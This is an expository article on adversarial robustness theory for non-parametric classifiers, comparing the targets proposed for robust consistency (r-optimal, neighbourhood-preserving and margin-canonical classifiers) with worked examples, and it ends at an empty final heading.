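# Robust consistency and the robust Bayes-optimal classifier in non-parametric learning

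## What is being asked of a robust learning rule

A machine-learning method is robustly consistent if, as the training data grow without limit, its classifiers approach the best performance that any classifier could reach against an attacker who may alter each input a little. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that achieves this best performance. Both ideas extend an older statistical theory without an attacker, in which a method succeeds if its error rate falls to the lowest level the data allow.

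The extension became necessary because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, show a picture of a panda that a neural network labels a wombat once noise too faint for a person to notice is added. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, describe an attacker who slightly defaces a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for a yield sign. The attacker they consider knows the type of classifier, its parameters and its training data, but cannot interfere with the training.

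### Accuracy, robustness and astuteness

Each example consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, which is either +1 or −1. The inputs belong to a metric space, a set with a distance $d(x,x')$ between any two of its members. For photographs, the distance might be the largest change in any single pixel. A probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ generates the examples. Two examples with the same input can have different labels, as when two patients have identical test results and only one is ill, so the theory uses the label probability $\eta(x)$, the probability that $x$ has the label +1. A classifier $f$ assigns a label to every point of the space, including points where no data ever fall.

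The accuracy of $f$ is the probability that $f(x)=y$ for a fresh example $(x,y)$. The most accurate classifier is the Bayes classifier, which predicts +1 where $\eta(x)\ge 1/2$ and −1 elsewhere. At an input with $\eta(x)=0.8$, it is right 80% of the time, and no classifier can do better there. Its overall accuracy is the average of $\max\{\eta(x), 1-\eta(x)\}$ over $x$.

A classifier is robust at $x$ with radius $r$ if it gives the same label to every point within distance $r$ of $x$. Robustness without accuracy is easy to get, since a classifier that always answers +1 is robust everywhere. It is also too much to ask at every point of the space. Any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary somewhere, and the points next to the boundary are fragile. Wang and colleagues therefore count robustness only at inputs that the data distribution generates, and they combine it with accuracy in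 a single score, astuteness. In the notation of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, it is

$$A_r(f,\mathcal{D}) = P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le r\big].$$

At $r=0$ this is plain accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as $r$ grows. (Wang and colleagues ask that the nearest differently labelled point lie at distance at least $r$, which differs from the formula only when that distance is exactly $r$.)

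Much of the literature works with the complement, adversarial risk, which equals one minus astuteness. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$L_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le r} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if it does not. The supremum stands for an attacker who searches the whole ball around $x$ and needs only one point with the wrong label. An example can count as an error in two ways. Either $f$ already misclassifies it, or $f$ classifies it correctly but changes its answer somewhere within $r$. Adversarial risk is the sum of the two probabilities, so it splits into the ordinary error rate and a term for correct but fragile answers.

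Astuteness is harder to measure than accuracy. A test set gives a direct estimate of accuracy, but measuring astuteness requires a guarantee, for each test input, that the classifier's prediction doesn't change anywhere in the ball around it. Wang and colleagues approximate astuteness in their experiments by running standard attacks, which can overestimate it because a better attack might succeed where these fail.

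The definition also assumes that moving an input by a distance of up to $r$ never changes its true class. Petersen and Zech make this condition part of their definition of an adversarial example. An altered input counts as adversarial only if a ground-truth classifier, which stands for human judgement, puts it in the same class as the original. Astuteness has no such condition, so if $r$ is large enough for a panda to become a real wombat within the ball, it still penalises a classifier that labels both correctly.

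### Three rules that learn by local vote

A parametric method fixes the form of the classifier in advance, such as a straight boundary, and uses the data to set a fixed number of parameters. The non-parametric methods considered here keep the training data and label a new point according to the training labels around it, so the boundary can become more complicated as the sample grows.

The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule finds the $k$ training inputs closest to $x$ and takes their majority label. A kernel classifier takes a weighted majority vote over all the training points, where $x_i$ has weight $K(d(x,x_i)/h_n)$. The function $K$ is usually decreasing, such as a Gaussian, and the bandwidth $h_n$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance when there are $n$ training points.

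The histogram classifier divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote within each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's version, for inputs that are lists of $d$ numbers, starts with one cube containing all the training inputs. It repeatedly splits any cube that holds more than $k_n$ of them into $2^d$ equal smaller cubes, until none does. Points in a cell with no training data, or outside the original cube, get the default label −1.

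To illustrate the rules on a line, suppose the training inputs 0.1 and 0.2 are labelled +1, 0.6 and 0.9 are labelled −1, and the new input is 0.35.

- The 1-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of 0.2 and answers +1.
- A kernel classifier with $K(u)=e^{-u^2}$ and bandwidth 0.1 gives 0.2 about 96% of the total vote, and also answers +1.
- A histogram that starts from the interval from 0 to 1 and allows two points per cell splits once. The new input then shares the left half with the two positive points, and the answer is +1.
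- With only one point allowed per cell, the splitting continues. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 ends up empty, and the answer at 0.35 is −1.

No training point near 0.35 has changed between the two histograms. The second answer comes from the default.

All three rules fit a common template, the weight function. Given training data $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a weight function assigns each training point a weight $w_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, with the weights at any $x$ summing to one, and answers +1 exactly when $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i > 0$. The weights may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. For nearest neighbours the weight is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ closest points and zero for the rest. For a kernel classifier it is

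$$w_i(x) = \frac{K\big(d(x,x_i)/h_n\big)}{\sum_j K\big(d(x,x_j)/h_n\big)}.$$

For a histogram, each of the $m$ training points in the cell of $x$ gets weight $1/m$, and all other points get zero. If the cell is empty, no point gets any weight, so the rule needs a default. In each case, the labels are used only in the final weighted vote. This restriction excludes some familiar non-parametric methods, such as decision trees that choose their splits using the labels, but it means that a single condition on the weights can determine the behaviour of many rules.

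### What ordinary consistency guarantees

A learning rule is consistent if its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the sample grows. Formally, for any distribution and any small $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned classifier's accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes classifier's.

Stone's classical result, in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), gives conditions on the weights that make a large family of local averages consistent. For nearest neighbours, $k$ must grow without limit, so that the vote averages out label noise, and $k/n$ must shrink to zero, so that the neighbours stay close to $x$. A fixed $k$ is not enough in general. If the Bayes classifier errs at rate $R^*$, the accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to $1-2R^*(1-R^*)$. For $R^*=0.1$, that is 82%, compared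 with 90% for the Bayes classifier. Similarly, a kernel classifier's bandwidth must shrink, but slowly enough that the number of points within it keeps growing.

Stone's theorem applies to ordinary finite-dimensional space. In more general metric spaces, the nearest-neighbour rule needs an extra condition to be consistent. *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) proves consistency for spaces that are finite-dimensional in a particular sense.

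A consistent classifier need not be robust. Accuracy is an average over inputs drawn from the data distribution, so consistency constrains the classifier's predictions only where the distribution generates data. An attacker can push an input into a region where no training or test example ever falls.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the intervals $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, with label +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The attacker's radius is $r=0.4$. We compare two classifiers, each of which predicts +1 below its threshold and −1 at or above it.

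| Threshold | Accuracy | Inputs the attacker can flip | Astuteness at $r=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | none | 100% |
| 1.1 | 100% | those from 0.7 to 1 | 85% |

With the threshold at 1.1, an attacker can move the input 0.9 to 1.2 and change its predicted label. The inputs vulnerable to such an attack cover 0.3 of a total length of 2, or 15% of the data. All thresholds between 1 and 2 have the same accuracy, however much data there is, because no example lands in that gap. The learning rule alone therefore determines where in the gap the threshold goes. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule puts it halfway between the rightmost positive and the leftmost negative training point, which tends to 1.5 as the sample grows.

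A classifier can have perfect accuracy and zero astuteness. Suppose we take the classifier with threshold 1.5 and reverse its answer at every rational number. An input drawn uniformly from an interval is rational with probability zero, so the accuracy is still 100%. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point, so the attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and the astuteness is zero. A rule that learned this classifier would be consistent on this distribution. The example is contrived, but it shows that high accuracy does not imply high astuteness in general.

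Adversarial examples can also arise when the empty space surrounds the data instead of separating the classes. Petersen and Zech place all the data on a line segment inside a higher-dimensional space, with the two classes meeting at its midpoint. A flat boundary that crosses the segment at the midpoint classifies every input correctly, whatever its angle. But if the boundary runs almost parallel to the segment, a tiny step off the segment takes an input across the boundary. They contrast this with distributions whose data fill all the space where a label makes sense, for which a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples under their definition. High-dimensional data such as images are unlikely to fill that space, since a photograph with added noise is usually no longer something a camera would have produced.

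### Where the question came from

Wang and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples arise from the data themselves or from a shortage of training samples, using the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule as a test case. They found that the answer depends on $k$. If $k$ stays fixed while the sample grows, then at inputs where the label is uncertain ($\eta(x)$ strictly between 0 and 1, and continuous nearby), the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the rule classifies differently shrinks to zero. This happens because, as the sample gets denser, clusters of $k$ neighbouring points that all carry the less likely label by chance appear ever closer to $x$.

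If instead $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, the regions where the rule is robust approach those of the Bayes classifier. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, ignoring the constant in the bound, $k$ would be about 22,700, more than a third of the sample. Wang and colleagues call such values too high to use in practice and leave open whether robustness requires them.

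Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extended the inquiry from one rule to weight functions in general. Wang and colleagues had asked a rule to be astute wherever the Bayes classifier is, but the Bayes classifier can itself be fragile. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore compare a rule with the classifier that has the highest astuteness at radius $r$, which *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) had proposed as a target. They ask whether the astuteness of the classifier a rule learns from $n$ examples approaches, as $n$ grows, the highest astuteness that any classifier attains on the distribution. A rule is $r$-consistent if it does so at every radius slightly below $r$. Ordinary consistency does not guarantee this, since the histogram rule is consistent but can still fall short when the two classes are more than $2r$ apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later offered another candidate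 for the target, a Bayes classifier extended into empty space.

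## Choosing the classifier to aim for

To study whether a robust learning rule approaches the best classifier, we first have to define which classifier is best. Without an attacker, the undisputed choice is the Bayes classifier. With an attacker, researchers have made four proposals. Wang and colleagues wanted a rule to be robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and Chaudhuri, in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, aimed instead for the highest astuteness at a chosen radius $r$. Two 2021 papers dropped the single radius. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, proposed the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, and Chowdhury and Urner, in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, which is almost the same.

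### Robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust

Wang and colleagues reasoned by analogy with ordinary consistency. If a rule's accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier, its robustness might do so too. To describe that limit they worked out where the Bayes classifier is robust. Let $X_r^+$ contain the inputs $x$ for which the label probability $\eta$ stays above 1/2 at every point closer to $x$ than $r$, and let $X_r^-$ contain those for which it stays below 1/2. The astuteness of the Bayes classifier $g$ is then

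$$A_r(g,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in X_r^+\}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in X_r^-\}\big].$$

An input deep inside a region with one likelier label contributes the probability of that label. An input near the boundary contributes nothing.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, with $\eta=0.8$ on the left half and $\eta=0.2$ on the right half. The Bayes classifier switches from +1 to −1 at 0.5 and is right 80% of the time. At $r=0.1$, inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are too close to the switch to count toward its astuteness, which is therefore $0.8\times 0.8=0.64$. At $r=0.2$, its astuteness is $0.8\times 0.6=0.48$. A classifier that always answers +1 is right half the time and has an astuteness of 0.5 at every radius, so at $r=0.2$ it is a better target than the Bayes classifier.

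An example that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri gave in 2020 is more extreme. Inputs are again uniform on $[0,1]$, and the label probability oscillates:

$$\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\frac{4\pi x}{r}, \qquad r=0.1.$$

The printed formula omits the 1/2 before the sine, so it runs from −1/2 to 3/2 and is not a probability. The wave repeats every 0.05, and the Bayes classifier changes its answer every 0.025. Its accuracy is $1/2+1/\pi$, or about 82%, but every input is well within 0.1 of a point it labels differently, so its astuteness is zero. The constant classifier again has astuteness 1/2, and no classifier does better. Switching labels anywhere makes the classifier non-robust in a band 0.2 wide around the switch, which lowers astuteness by about 0.1, and aligning the switch with the waves recovers less than 0.02.

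In this example, the target of Wang and colleagues does not require a learning rule to be robust anywhere, because the Bayes classifier is not robust at any input. A rule can learn the oscillating classifier, which has zero astuteness, and still be robust everywhere the Bayes classifier is.

The target is also ambiguous because Bayes classifiers that differ only where no data fall can lead to different standards of robustness, as those with thresholds 1.5 and 1.1 do in the earlier two-interval example.

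### The highest astuteness at a fixed radius

An $r$-optimal classifier avoids both difficulties because it is defined directly in terms of astuteness. A classifier is $r$-optimal if it attains $A_r^*(\mathcal{D})$, the highest astuteness that any classifier attains on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ at radius $r$.

To find a classifier to aim for, Yang and his co-authors looked only at the inputs where a classifier is robust. For any classifier $f$, let $S_+$ be the points that $f$ robustly labels +1 and $S_-$ the points that it robustly labels −1. Only examples with inputs in these two regions can count towards astuteness. The regions must be more than $2r$ apart, because if a point of $S_+$ and a point of $S_-$ were within $2r$ of each other, their midpoint would be within $r$ of both, and $f$ would have to give it both labels.

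The reverse holds as well. Given any two regions more than $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around their points do not overlap across the two regions. A classifier can therefore answer +1 within $r$ of $S_+$, −1 within $r$ of $S_-$, and anything elsewhere. Choosing the best classifier thus comes down to choosing the best pair of regions:

$$\max_{S_+,\,S_-}\; \int_{S_+}\eta(x)\,d\mu(x)+\int_{S_-}\big(1-\eta(x)\big)\,d\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(S_+,S_-)>2r,$$

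where $\mu$ is the distribution of the inputs. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* has "at least $2r$" in the constraint, because its definition of robustness tolerates a differently labelled point at distance exactly $r$. At $r=0$ the regions need only be disjoint, each input goes to its likelier label, and the solution is the Bayes classifier. With more than two labels, the construction has one region for each.

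Where the constraint binds, the optimal label of an input depends on the label probability there, on how much probability with the opposite label lies nearby, and on how much other probability conflicts with that nearby probability in turn. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about data from two or three Gaussian classes. The robust optimum can't be found one point at a time, as the Bayes classifier can, and finding it took new theoretical tools.

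The definition of $r$-consistency turns this target into a test for learning rules. Let $f_n$ be the classifier that a rule learns from $n$ examples. The rule is $r$-consistent if, for any distribution $\mathcal{D}$, any $\varepsilon,\delta\in(0,1)$ and any $\gamma$ with $0<\gamma<r$, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$A_{r-\gamma}(f_n,\mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; A_r^*(\mathcal{D})-\varepsilon.$$

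Both sides are scores, so $f_n$ need not resemble any particular $r$-optimal classifier. This matters because there are usually many of them. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ play the same roles as in ordinary consistency. The slack $\gamma$ is new and lets the learned classifier face a slightly weaker attacker than the one that defines the benchmark.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's reason for the slack is that when the classes lie exactly $2r$ apart, a finite sample may not reveal the exact position of the only boundary that protects both. Suppose half the data sit at 0 with label −1, half sit at 1 with label +1, and $r=0.5$. If an input counts as robust when no differently labelled point is closer than $r$, as Wang and colleagues have it, then a boundary at exactly 0.5 gives astuteness 1. A kernel classifier with a Gaussian kernel and bandwidth $h$ puts its boundary at

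$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{h^2}{2}\ln\frac{n_-}{n_+},$$

where $n_-$ and $n_+$ count the training points of each label. With $h=0.1$ and counts of 520 and 480, the boundary is at about 0.5004. The input at 1 is now fragile at radius 0.5, and astuteness there is only one half. A larger sample and a smaller bandwidth shrink the error but almost never remove it, so at radius 0.5 the classifier would keep failing. At radius 0.499 its astuteness is already 1.

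### A separate region for each input

Every result about the $r$-optimal classifier takes $r$ as given. The two 2021 papers argue against using one $r$ for the whole distribution, because classes may be close together in one part of the space and far apart in another.

Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in the plane. The points $(-1,\,0.9)$ and $(1,\,0.9)$ have one label, and the points $(-1,\,1.1)$ and $(1,\,2)$ have the other. On the left, the classes are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can protect all four points at a radius above 0.1. The horizontal line at height 1 is optimal at $r=0.1$. On the right, that line passes 0.1 above the point $(1,\,0.9)$, although the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. Bending the line upwards there would not improve the score at $r=0.1$. Raising $r$ would make the bend worthwhile, but it would also make it impossible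 to protect both left-hand points.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's remedy is to extend the Bayes classifier into the empty space. Let $\mu^+$ be the set of possible inputs with $\eta(x)\ge 1/2$, and $\mu^-$ the set with $\eta(x)<1/2$. The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier predicts +1 at a point if the point is at least as close to $\mu^+$ as to $\mu^-$, and −1 otherwise. It agrees with the Bayes classifier on possible inputs and assigns every other point the label of the nearest possible input. In the four-point example, its boundary passes through the midpoint of each vertical pair, which gives the point $(1,\,0.9)$ a robust radius of 0.55.

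The classifier comes with its own measure of robustness, in which a region $V_x$ that depends on the distribution replaces the ball of radius $r$. For an input $x$ with $\eta(x)>1/2$,

$$V_x=\{x' : d(x,x')<d(x',\,\mu^-\cup\mu^{1/2})\},$$

where $\mu^-$ now holds the inputs with $\eta<1/2$ and $\mu^{1/2}$ those with $\eta=1/2$ exactly. So $V_x$ contains the points that are closer to $x$ than to any input for which +1 is not the likelier label. For $\eta(x)<1/2$ the definition mirrors this one, and for $\eta(x)=1/2$ the region is the single point $x$, because either label is as good there.

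The regions reach the boundary, which a finite sample cannot locate exactly, so the definition of convergence needs some slack here too. For a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the shrunken region $V_x^\kappa$ contains the points with $d(x,x')<\kappa\, d(x',\mu^-\cup\mu^{1/2})$. If the only opposing input is at distance $D$ from $x$, then on the line through the two inputs $V_x$ extends $D/2$ towards it and without limit in the other direction. $V_x^{0.5}$ extends $D/3$ towards it and $D$ away from it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a rule neighbourhood-consistent if, for every $\kappa<1$, its astuteness over the regions $V_x^\kappa$ approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier as the sample grows. Nearest-neighbour rules achieve this if $k$ grows fast enough, and histogram rules do not.

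Two theorems support the proposal. Theorem 4 shows that the neighbourhood-preserving classifier's astuteness equals the Bayes classifier's accuracy if astuteness is measured over the regions $V_x$ instead of over balls. Robustness in this sense therefore does not reduce accuracy. The result holds because every point of $V_x$ is closer to $x$ than to any input of the other class, so the classifier gives it the same label as $x$.

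Theorem 5 concerns the robustness of any classifier $f$ that is astute over some other collection of regions $U_x$, with astuteness equal to the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. For any such $f$, at least one $V_x$ is not contained in the corresponding $U_x$, so the regions $U_x$ cannot all be strictly larger than the regions $V_x$. According to the proof, enlarging a $V_x$ must make it overlap the region of some input with the other label, and $f$ cannot give both labels to a shared point.

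That step fails because an enlarged region can take in points that lie only in the regions of inputs with the *same* label. Suppose $(0,1)$ and $(10,1)$ are labeled +1, and $(0,-1)$ and $(10,-1)$ are labeled −1. The region $V_x$ for $(0,1)$ is the part of the upper half-plane to the left of a slanted line through $(5,0)$, since points beyond that line are closer to $(10,-1)$. The classifier that predicts +1 above the horizontal axis and −1 below is accurate, and it is robust at $(0,1)$ over the whole upper half-plane, which strictly contains $V_x$. The same is true of the other three points, each with its own half-plane. So Theorem 5 is false as worded.

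A weaker statement holds if no input has $\eta = 1/2$. In that case, any classifier that matches the Bayes classifier's accuracy and is robust over every $V_x$ agrees with the neighbourhood-preserving classifier at every point strictly closer to one class than to the other. Each such point lies in $V_x$ for some input $x$ in the closer class, which fixes its label. The classifier in the counterexample is the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, and its robust regions are larger than the sets $V_x$.

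Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe their classifier as a local maximum of robustness among classifiers as accurate as the Bayes classifier. By "local" they mean that another accurate classifier may be more robust in some places but not in all of them. A boundary need not be at the midpoint between two inputs to have this property. If two inputs with opposite labels are at 0 and 1, a boundary at 0.2 gives them robust radii of 0.2 and 0.8, and no other boundary increases both. The midpoint differs in splitting the distance evenly. Under the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, each input has a robust radius of at least half the distance to the nearest input of the other class, and no accurate classifier can give more than half to both members of the closest opposing pair. Neither fact implies that the classifier has the highest astuteness at any particular $r$.

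Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at their target, the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. They take the two regions where all Bayes classifiers agree, one for each label, along with the closures of both, and give any remaining point the label of the closer region. Their classifier differs from the neighbourhood-preserving one only in how it treats ties and in assuming that $\eta=1/2$ has probability zero.

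The two papers measure robustness differently. Chowdhury and Urner use the largest ball around $x$ on which a classifier's label stays constant. Their adaptive robust loss counts an error at $(x,y)$ if the classifier mislabels $x$, or if its ball does not contain the margin-canonical classifier's ball. They point out that this is not technically a loss function, because it depends on the unknown Bayes classifier as well as on the prediction and the example.

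### Three points under two targets

The practical difference between the $r$-optimal and the neighbourhood-preserving classifier shows up on a distribution with three possible inputs on a line:

- the input 0 has label −1 and probability 0.4;
- the input 1 has label +1 and probability 0.2;
- the input 5 has label +1 and probability 0.4.

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier puts its boundary at 0.5 and labels all three inputs correctly. At $r=0.6$ an attacker can push the inputs 0 and 1 across the boundary, so only the input 5 counts towards the astuteness, which is 0.4.

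At $r=0.6$, a classifier can protect two inputs with opposite labels only if they are more than 1.2 apart. The inputs 0 and 1 are too close, so it can protect at most one of them. Protecting 0 and 5 gives an astuteness of $0.4+0.4=0.8$, while protecting 1 and 5 gives 0.6, so the highest astuteness is 0.8. Any classifier with its boundary between 0.6 and 4.4 achieves this and is therefore $r$-optimal, but accuracy depends on where the boundary is. A classifier with its boundary at 0.7 labels the input 1 correctly, though not robustly, and has accuracy 1. A classifier with its boundary at 3 mislabels the input 1 and has accuracy 0.8.

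At $r=1.1$ that freedom is gone, because the ball around 0 now includes the point 1. A classifier that is robust at 0 must therefore predict −1 at 1, where the correct label is always +1. The optimum does this, so it is always wrong at 1.

| Radius | Highest astuteness | Inputs the $r$-optimal classifier protects | Accuracy of the $r$-optimal classifier | Astuteness of the neighbourhood-preserving classifier |
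|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0, 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 and 5 | 0.8 or 1, depending on the boundary | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 and 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At $r=3$, the inputs 0 and 5 are also too close together to both be protected, so the optimum protects both positive inputs and mislabels 0, which it had protected at $r=1.1$. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the same in every row, and its accuracy is always 1.

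The neighbourhood-preserving classifier has astuteness 1 over its own regions. The region $V_x$ is everything below 0.5 for the point 0, everything above 0.5 for 1, and everything above 2.5 for 5. For 5, $V_x$ again understates how far the classifier's prediction stays the same, since the nearest point it labels differently is 4.5 away. With $\kappa=0.5$, the regions for 0, 1 and 5 are $(-1,\,1/3)$, $(2/3,\,2)$ and $(10/3,\,10)$, and they widen with the distance to the opposing class.

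The $r$-optimal classifier depends on how probable each input is. If the input 1 had probability 0.5 and the input 0 only 0.1, this classifier at $r=0.6$ would be robust at 1 but not at 0. The neighbourhood-preserving boundary would stay at 0.5, because it depends only on which inputs can occur and on the likelier label of each.

### When the targets agree

If the classes are far enough apart, the choice of target does not affect the adversarial risk. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the lowest adversarial risk at radius $r$ equals the Bayes classifier's error rate if and only if some Bayes classifier has no data within $r$ of its boundary. This is because a Bayes classifier errs at most half the time on any input near its boundary, while the attacker succeeds there every time. When a Bayes classifier with this margin exists, the midpoint boundary also leaves a margin of $r$, so the neighbourhood-preserving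 classifier is $r$-optimal too.

They extend this to classes that are nearly separate, using a function they call the margin rate. A classifier's boundary susceptibility at radius $r$ is the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. The margin rate $\Phi(r)$ is the boundary susceptibility of the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. If $\Phi(r)\le\varepsilon$, two things follow:

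- the margin-canonical classifier's adversarial risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible;
- any $r$-optimal classifier's ordinary error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes classifier's.

Both follow from one chain of inequalities. Every classifier's adversarial risk is at least its error rate, which is at least the Bayes error rate. The margin-canonical classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the Bayes error rate by at most $\Phi(r)$, so the lowest possible adversarial risk lies in the same $\varepsilon$-wide interval.

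When labels are noisy, classifiers with similar scores can make very different predictions. In one of Chowdhury and Urner's constructions, the data is spread evenly over two separate rectangles, each 1 wide and 2 high, side by side in the plane. The label +1 has probability 0.55 in the upper half of each rectangle and 0.45 in the lower half. The Bayes classifier splits the rectangles horizontally and is right 55% of the time. At $r=0.1$ its boundary susceptibility is only 10%, but its astuteness is $0.9\times0.55=0.495$, just below the 0.5 of a constant classifier. The $r$-optimal classifier therefore gives each rectangle a single label and disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half the data. Chowdhury and Urner show that without label noise, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data.

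If the radius $r$ is too large, the Bayes classifier and the $r$-optimal classifier can differ even without noise. For example, if two equally likely inputs have opposite labels and are less than $r$ apart, the Bayes classifier is always right but has astuteness 0. An $r$-optimal classifier must give both inputs the same label, so its accuracy and astuteness are both 1/2. Any learning method that converges to the best accuracy is then far from the best astuteness, and vice versa.

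### The case for each target

The advantage of Wang and colleagues' target over the $r$-optimal classifier is stability. They considered keeping the largest subset of the training data in which opposite labels are far apart, but rejected it because the subset remains unstable even for large samples. If the inputs 0 and 1 in the three-point example each had probability 0.3, protecting either one would be equally good at $r=0.6$, and the subset would keep whichever appeared more often in the sample. Two equally large samples could then lead to opposite predictions at a point such as 0.8, however much data there was. The definition of $r$-consistency allows this because both predictions lead to an astuteness of 0.7, but anyone who needs reproducible predictions may still object.

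The experiments in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* give some evidence in favour of the $r$-optimal target. Yang and his co-authors trained 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers on nine data sets after removing points by one of two methods. The first was designed to approximate the $r$-optimal classifier, and the second, by Wang and colleagues, to match the Bayes classifier where it is robust. The first method gave a larger average distance to the nearest adversarial example on five data sets and tied on the other four. Yang and his co-authors believe the difference in targets explains this. However, they measured distances only at inputs the classifier labelled correctly, so the comparison does not show whether the larger distances came with lower accuracy.

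The stronger argument for the $r$-optimal classifier is that if an attacker can move an input by up to $r$ and no further, $A_r^*$ makes the fewest possible errors at that radius. The argument is weaker when $r$ does not describe a known attacker. In the same experiments, for example, Yang et al. used $r=0.3$ for all nine data sets, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, because that value balanced robustness and accuracy.

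The neighbourhood-preserving and margin-canonical classifiers need no such choice and lose no accuracy, which suits applications where a wrong answer on an unaltered input is as harmful as a successful attack. But their guaranteed protection is only proportional to the distance between the classes. If the data fill the space, as in the oscillating example, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is identical to the Bayes classifier and has zero astuteness at $r=0.1$. It is also sensitive to rare inputs. Even if the input 1 in the three-point example had probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, it would keep the boundary at 0.5, and at $r=0.6$ an attacker could still change the prediction for every example at 0.

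It is also harder to check whether a classifier has reached these targets, because the regions $V_x$ depend on exactly where data can occur, which nobody knows outside synthetic examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether an algorithm could learn some other target that balances accuracy and robustness better on all distributions.

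## Working out the best robust accuracy a distribution or dataset allows

A classifier with an astuteness of 0.60 at radius $r$ is close to the best possible if the highest astuteness on the distribution, $A_r^*$, is 0.62, but poor if $A_r^*$ is 0.95. For the three-point distribution in the last section, we could find $A_r^*$ by trying every set of inputs that a classifier might protect. This is infeasible for a continuous distribution, or for a dataset with a thousand examples and $2^{1000}$ subsets. Both cases become manageable if we look for the attacker's best strategy as well as the classifier's.

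### Whether a best classifier exists

Astuteness could approach a limit along a sequence of classifiers without any of them reaching it, so there might be no most astute classifier. This can't happen with ordinary accuracy, because the Bayes classifier attains the maximum. The robust optimum can't be found one input at a time, so its existence needs a separate proof.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that an $r$-optimal classifier exists when inputs are lists of $d$ numbers and a norm measures distance. They require at least one of the two classes to have a density, which means that it puts no probability on sets of zero volume. They take a sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risk falls towards the lowest possible value, and look for a limit. The regions that these classifiers label +1 may not converge,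 since they could consist of ever finer stripes. But the risk depends only on regions expanded by $r$, which contain every point from which an attacker can reach the original region, and expansion fills the gaps between fine stripes. Awasthi and colleagues show that some subsequence of the expanded regions converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The density condition makes that exception harmless, and the limiting classifier has the lowest risk. The conference version of the paper lacked the density condition. A finite dataset has no density, but a best subset to protect always exists because there are only finitely many subsets.

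They also show that some $r$-optimal classifier labels a point +1 only if the point lies in a ball of radius $r$ that is labeled entirely +1. If a +1 point lies in no such ball, no positive input within $r$ of it is robust. Relabeling all such points −1 therefore loses no robust positive input, and it may make nearby negative inputs robust. In the oscillating example of the last section, the Bayes classifier alternates between +1 and −1 in stripes 0.025 wide. At $r=0.1$ every +1 stripe is too narrow to contain such a ball (if the classifier answers −1 outside the interval), so relabeling gives the constant classifier −1 and raises astuteness from zero to the optimum of 1/2.

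Where one $r$-optimal classifier exists, there are usually others. If two of them label the regions $A$ and $B$ as +1, then the classifiers with regions $A\cup B$ and $A\cap B$ are also $r$-optimal, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove for Euclidean space that if we expand all four regions by $r$, the probabilities of the expanded union and intersection add up to no more than those of the expanded $A$ and $B$. The same then holds for the adversarial risks, so since $A$ and $B$ have the lowest risk, the union and the intersection must have it too.

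### An attacker who moves first

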